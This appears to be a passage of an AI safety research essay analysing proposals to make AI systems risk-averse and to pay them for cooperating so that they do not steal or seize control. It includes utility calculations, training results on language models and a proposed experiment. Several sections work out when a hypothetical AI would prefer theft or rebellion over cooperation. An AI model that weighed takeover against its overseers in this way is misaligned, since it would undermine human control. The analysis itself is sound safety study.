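Too much risk aversion creates a different problem, because it can make the AI prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a large, less likely gain from cooperation. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. If α is 0.01, theft has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperation 0.50. If α is 0.1, even $10 gives the AI most of its maximum utility, so theft has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperation 0.51. The AI begins to prefer theft when α is about 0.072.

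The models in the benchmark are far from this target. With α at 0.01, an AI would discount the gamble by about 1 per cent when the average payoff is 10 dollars, but by 50 per cent when the average payoff is 10 million dollars.

The proposed utility function also has prudence. An AI that applied it to each period's spending, and faced the 150-or-50 problem in dollars, would save 6.0 dollars at even odds and 10.4 if it planned for a 0.6 chance of the low income. But Forethought applies the function to total wealth, which gives an AI no reason to move spending between periods.

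### Would it seize control to feel safer?

An AI this risk-averse cares a great deal about catastrophes, and taking over might let it prevent them. Forethought replies that the AI could use its payment to make a catastrophe less severe, which it would value almost as much as preventing it.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening and only a successful takeover would prevent it. If the AI rebels, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If it cooperates, there is a 9.8 per cent chance of a catastrophe without payment and a 10.2 per cent chance of one with payment. Spending 394 dollars on the AI's goals would remove 98 per cent of the catastrophe's disutility, so the AI treats cooperation as equivalent to a chance of catastrophe of just under 10 per cent and still cooperates.

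This reply works only if the payment is as dependable in a catastrophe as at other times. If the chance of payment fell to 45 per cent in a catastrophe, an agent that cooperated would have an 11 per cent chance of facing a catastrophe and not being paid. If the catastrophe were bad enough, no payment could then make cooperating more attractive than rebelling. The household that doubted its bank had a similar problem.

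Forethought recognises that whether an AI would refuse instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how confident it is that it could use its payment in a catastrophe. An AI that is 90 per cent sure would tolerate roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. Forethought concedes that this tolerance does not solve the problem when the original risk is tiny, and advises against giving such an AI the sole goal of maximising welfare.

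A takeover might also protect the AI's goals from unpredictable events over the long run, but Forethought argues that this uncertainty makes a failed rebellion worse too. With exponential utility, adding the same independent noise to cooperation and to failed rebellion multiplies the disutility of each by the same factor. If a takeover is worth $1,000 to the AI, the noise raises the payment needed for cooperation only from $392.95 to at most $393.18.

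The calculation is correct, but it assumes equal noise after cooperation and after failed rebellion. The noise could differ because developers might shut down a failed rebel, while a cooperative AI would continue to affect the world. Suppose there is no noise after a failed rebellion, but there is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 25 dollars after cooperation. No payment would then persuade an AI that is only 51 per cent sure of receiving it. An AI that is 90 per cent sure could still accept a deal with a standard deviation of up to about 179 dollars. Both replies therefore have more room for error when the payment is credible.

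### Does the training extend to higher stakes?

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the proposal matters most when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. Training on examples of risk-averse answers raised this to around 70 per cent. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 per cent, and adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39 per cent.

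The improvement is large, but even the best versions took the risky option in roughly 30 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable safeguard. The gambles in the study are also hypothetical, so a model that passes the test might behave differently if it had a real chance to seize resources.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to behave as if they always had a written description of a risk-averse character. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best versions of two Qwen models made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on the original format. The two Gemma models did not show this advantage, and the larger one became too cautious to take gambles that the target utility function favours.

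All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, while their preference for acquiring wealth barely changed. Greater impatience would reduce saving, so training a model to be risk-averse might not make it hold larger reserves.

One of the format changes replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". This resembles ambiguity, because "likely" might mean 60 or 90 per cent. But the test does not distinguish safe choices due to risk aversion from safe choices due to uncertainty about the odds.

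### When doubt and dislike of risk disagree

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from a wish to avoid the worst outcomes. The two attitudes can lead to different choices because either option can be ambiguous.

The next table adds worst-case planning to Forethought's example. The average chances are the same in every row, so an AI that averages them would always cooperate for about 393 dollars.

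| What the AI doubts | Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment a worst-case AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 50% | $393 |
| The takeover | 51% | 30% to 70% | $89 |
| The payment | 41% to 61% | 50% | No amount is enough |
| Both | 41% to 61% | 30% to 70% | $132 |

With aversion to known risk held fixed, an AI that plans for the worst case will accept a much smaller payment instead of rebelling if it doubts its ability to take over, but it will rebel if it doubts only that it will be paid. A pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented acts might reject a takeover because it is unprecedented, but it could also distrust an offer of payment for the same reason.

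Forethought points out that an AI might be risk-averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it considers rebelling. It therefore suggests paying AIs during ordinary training, using a formula that makes their utility rise in step with their reward. Trainers would not need to know the odds the AI assumes. But this method rewards good results under the true odds, so it would teach risk aversion but not necessarily caution about model error.

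### An experiment to isolate model error

An experiment could isolate the effect of model error by varying the set of possible models while keeping the average odds fixed. An agent would have 100 units of compute now and receive either 150 or 50 next period. The researchers would tell the agent either the exact chance of a shortage or two possible values for it, and measure how much compute the agent saved. The table shows the predicted reserves for two reward functions, the logarithm of compute used and the quadratic function from the household examples.

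| Chance of a shortage | Logarithmic reward, averaging agent | Logarithmic reward, worst-case agent | Quadratic reward, averaging agent | Quadratic reward, worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 0 | 10 |

Prudence could not explain any reserve an agent holds under the quadratic reward. Each agent should choose which of two labels brings the larger supply and face only one draw, as in the single-draw saving experiment with people. It should also keep no memory of earlier trials.

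An agent might still save more because it wrongly believes that a shortage is likely. To check this, the researchers could guarantee its compute supply in a separate trial and ask what it would pay for a small bet that a shortage will occur and for another that it won't. If each bet pays 1, an agent that believes the chance of a shortage is 0.6 would pay 0.6 for the first bet and 0.4 for the second. A worst-case agent that considers both 0.4 and 0.6 possible would pay only 0.4 for each.
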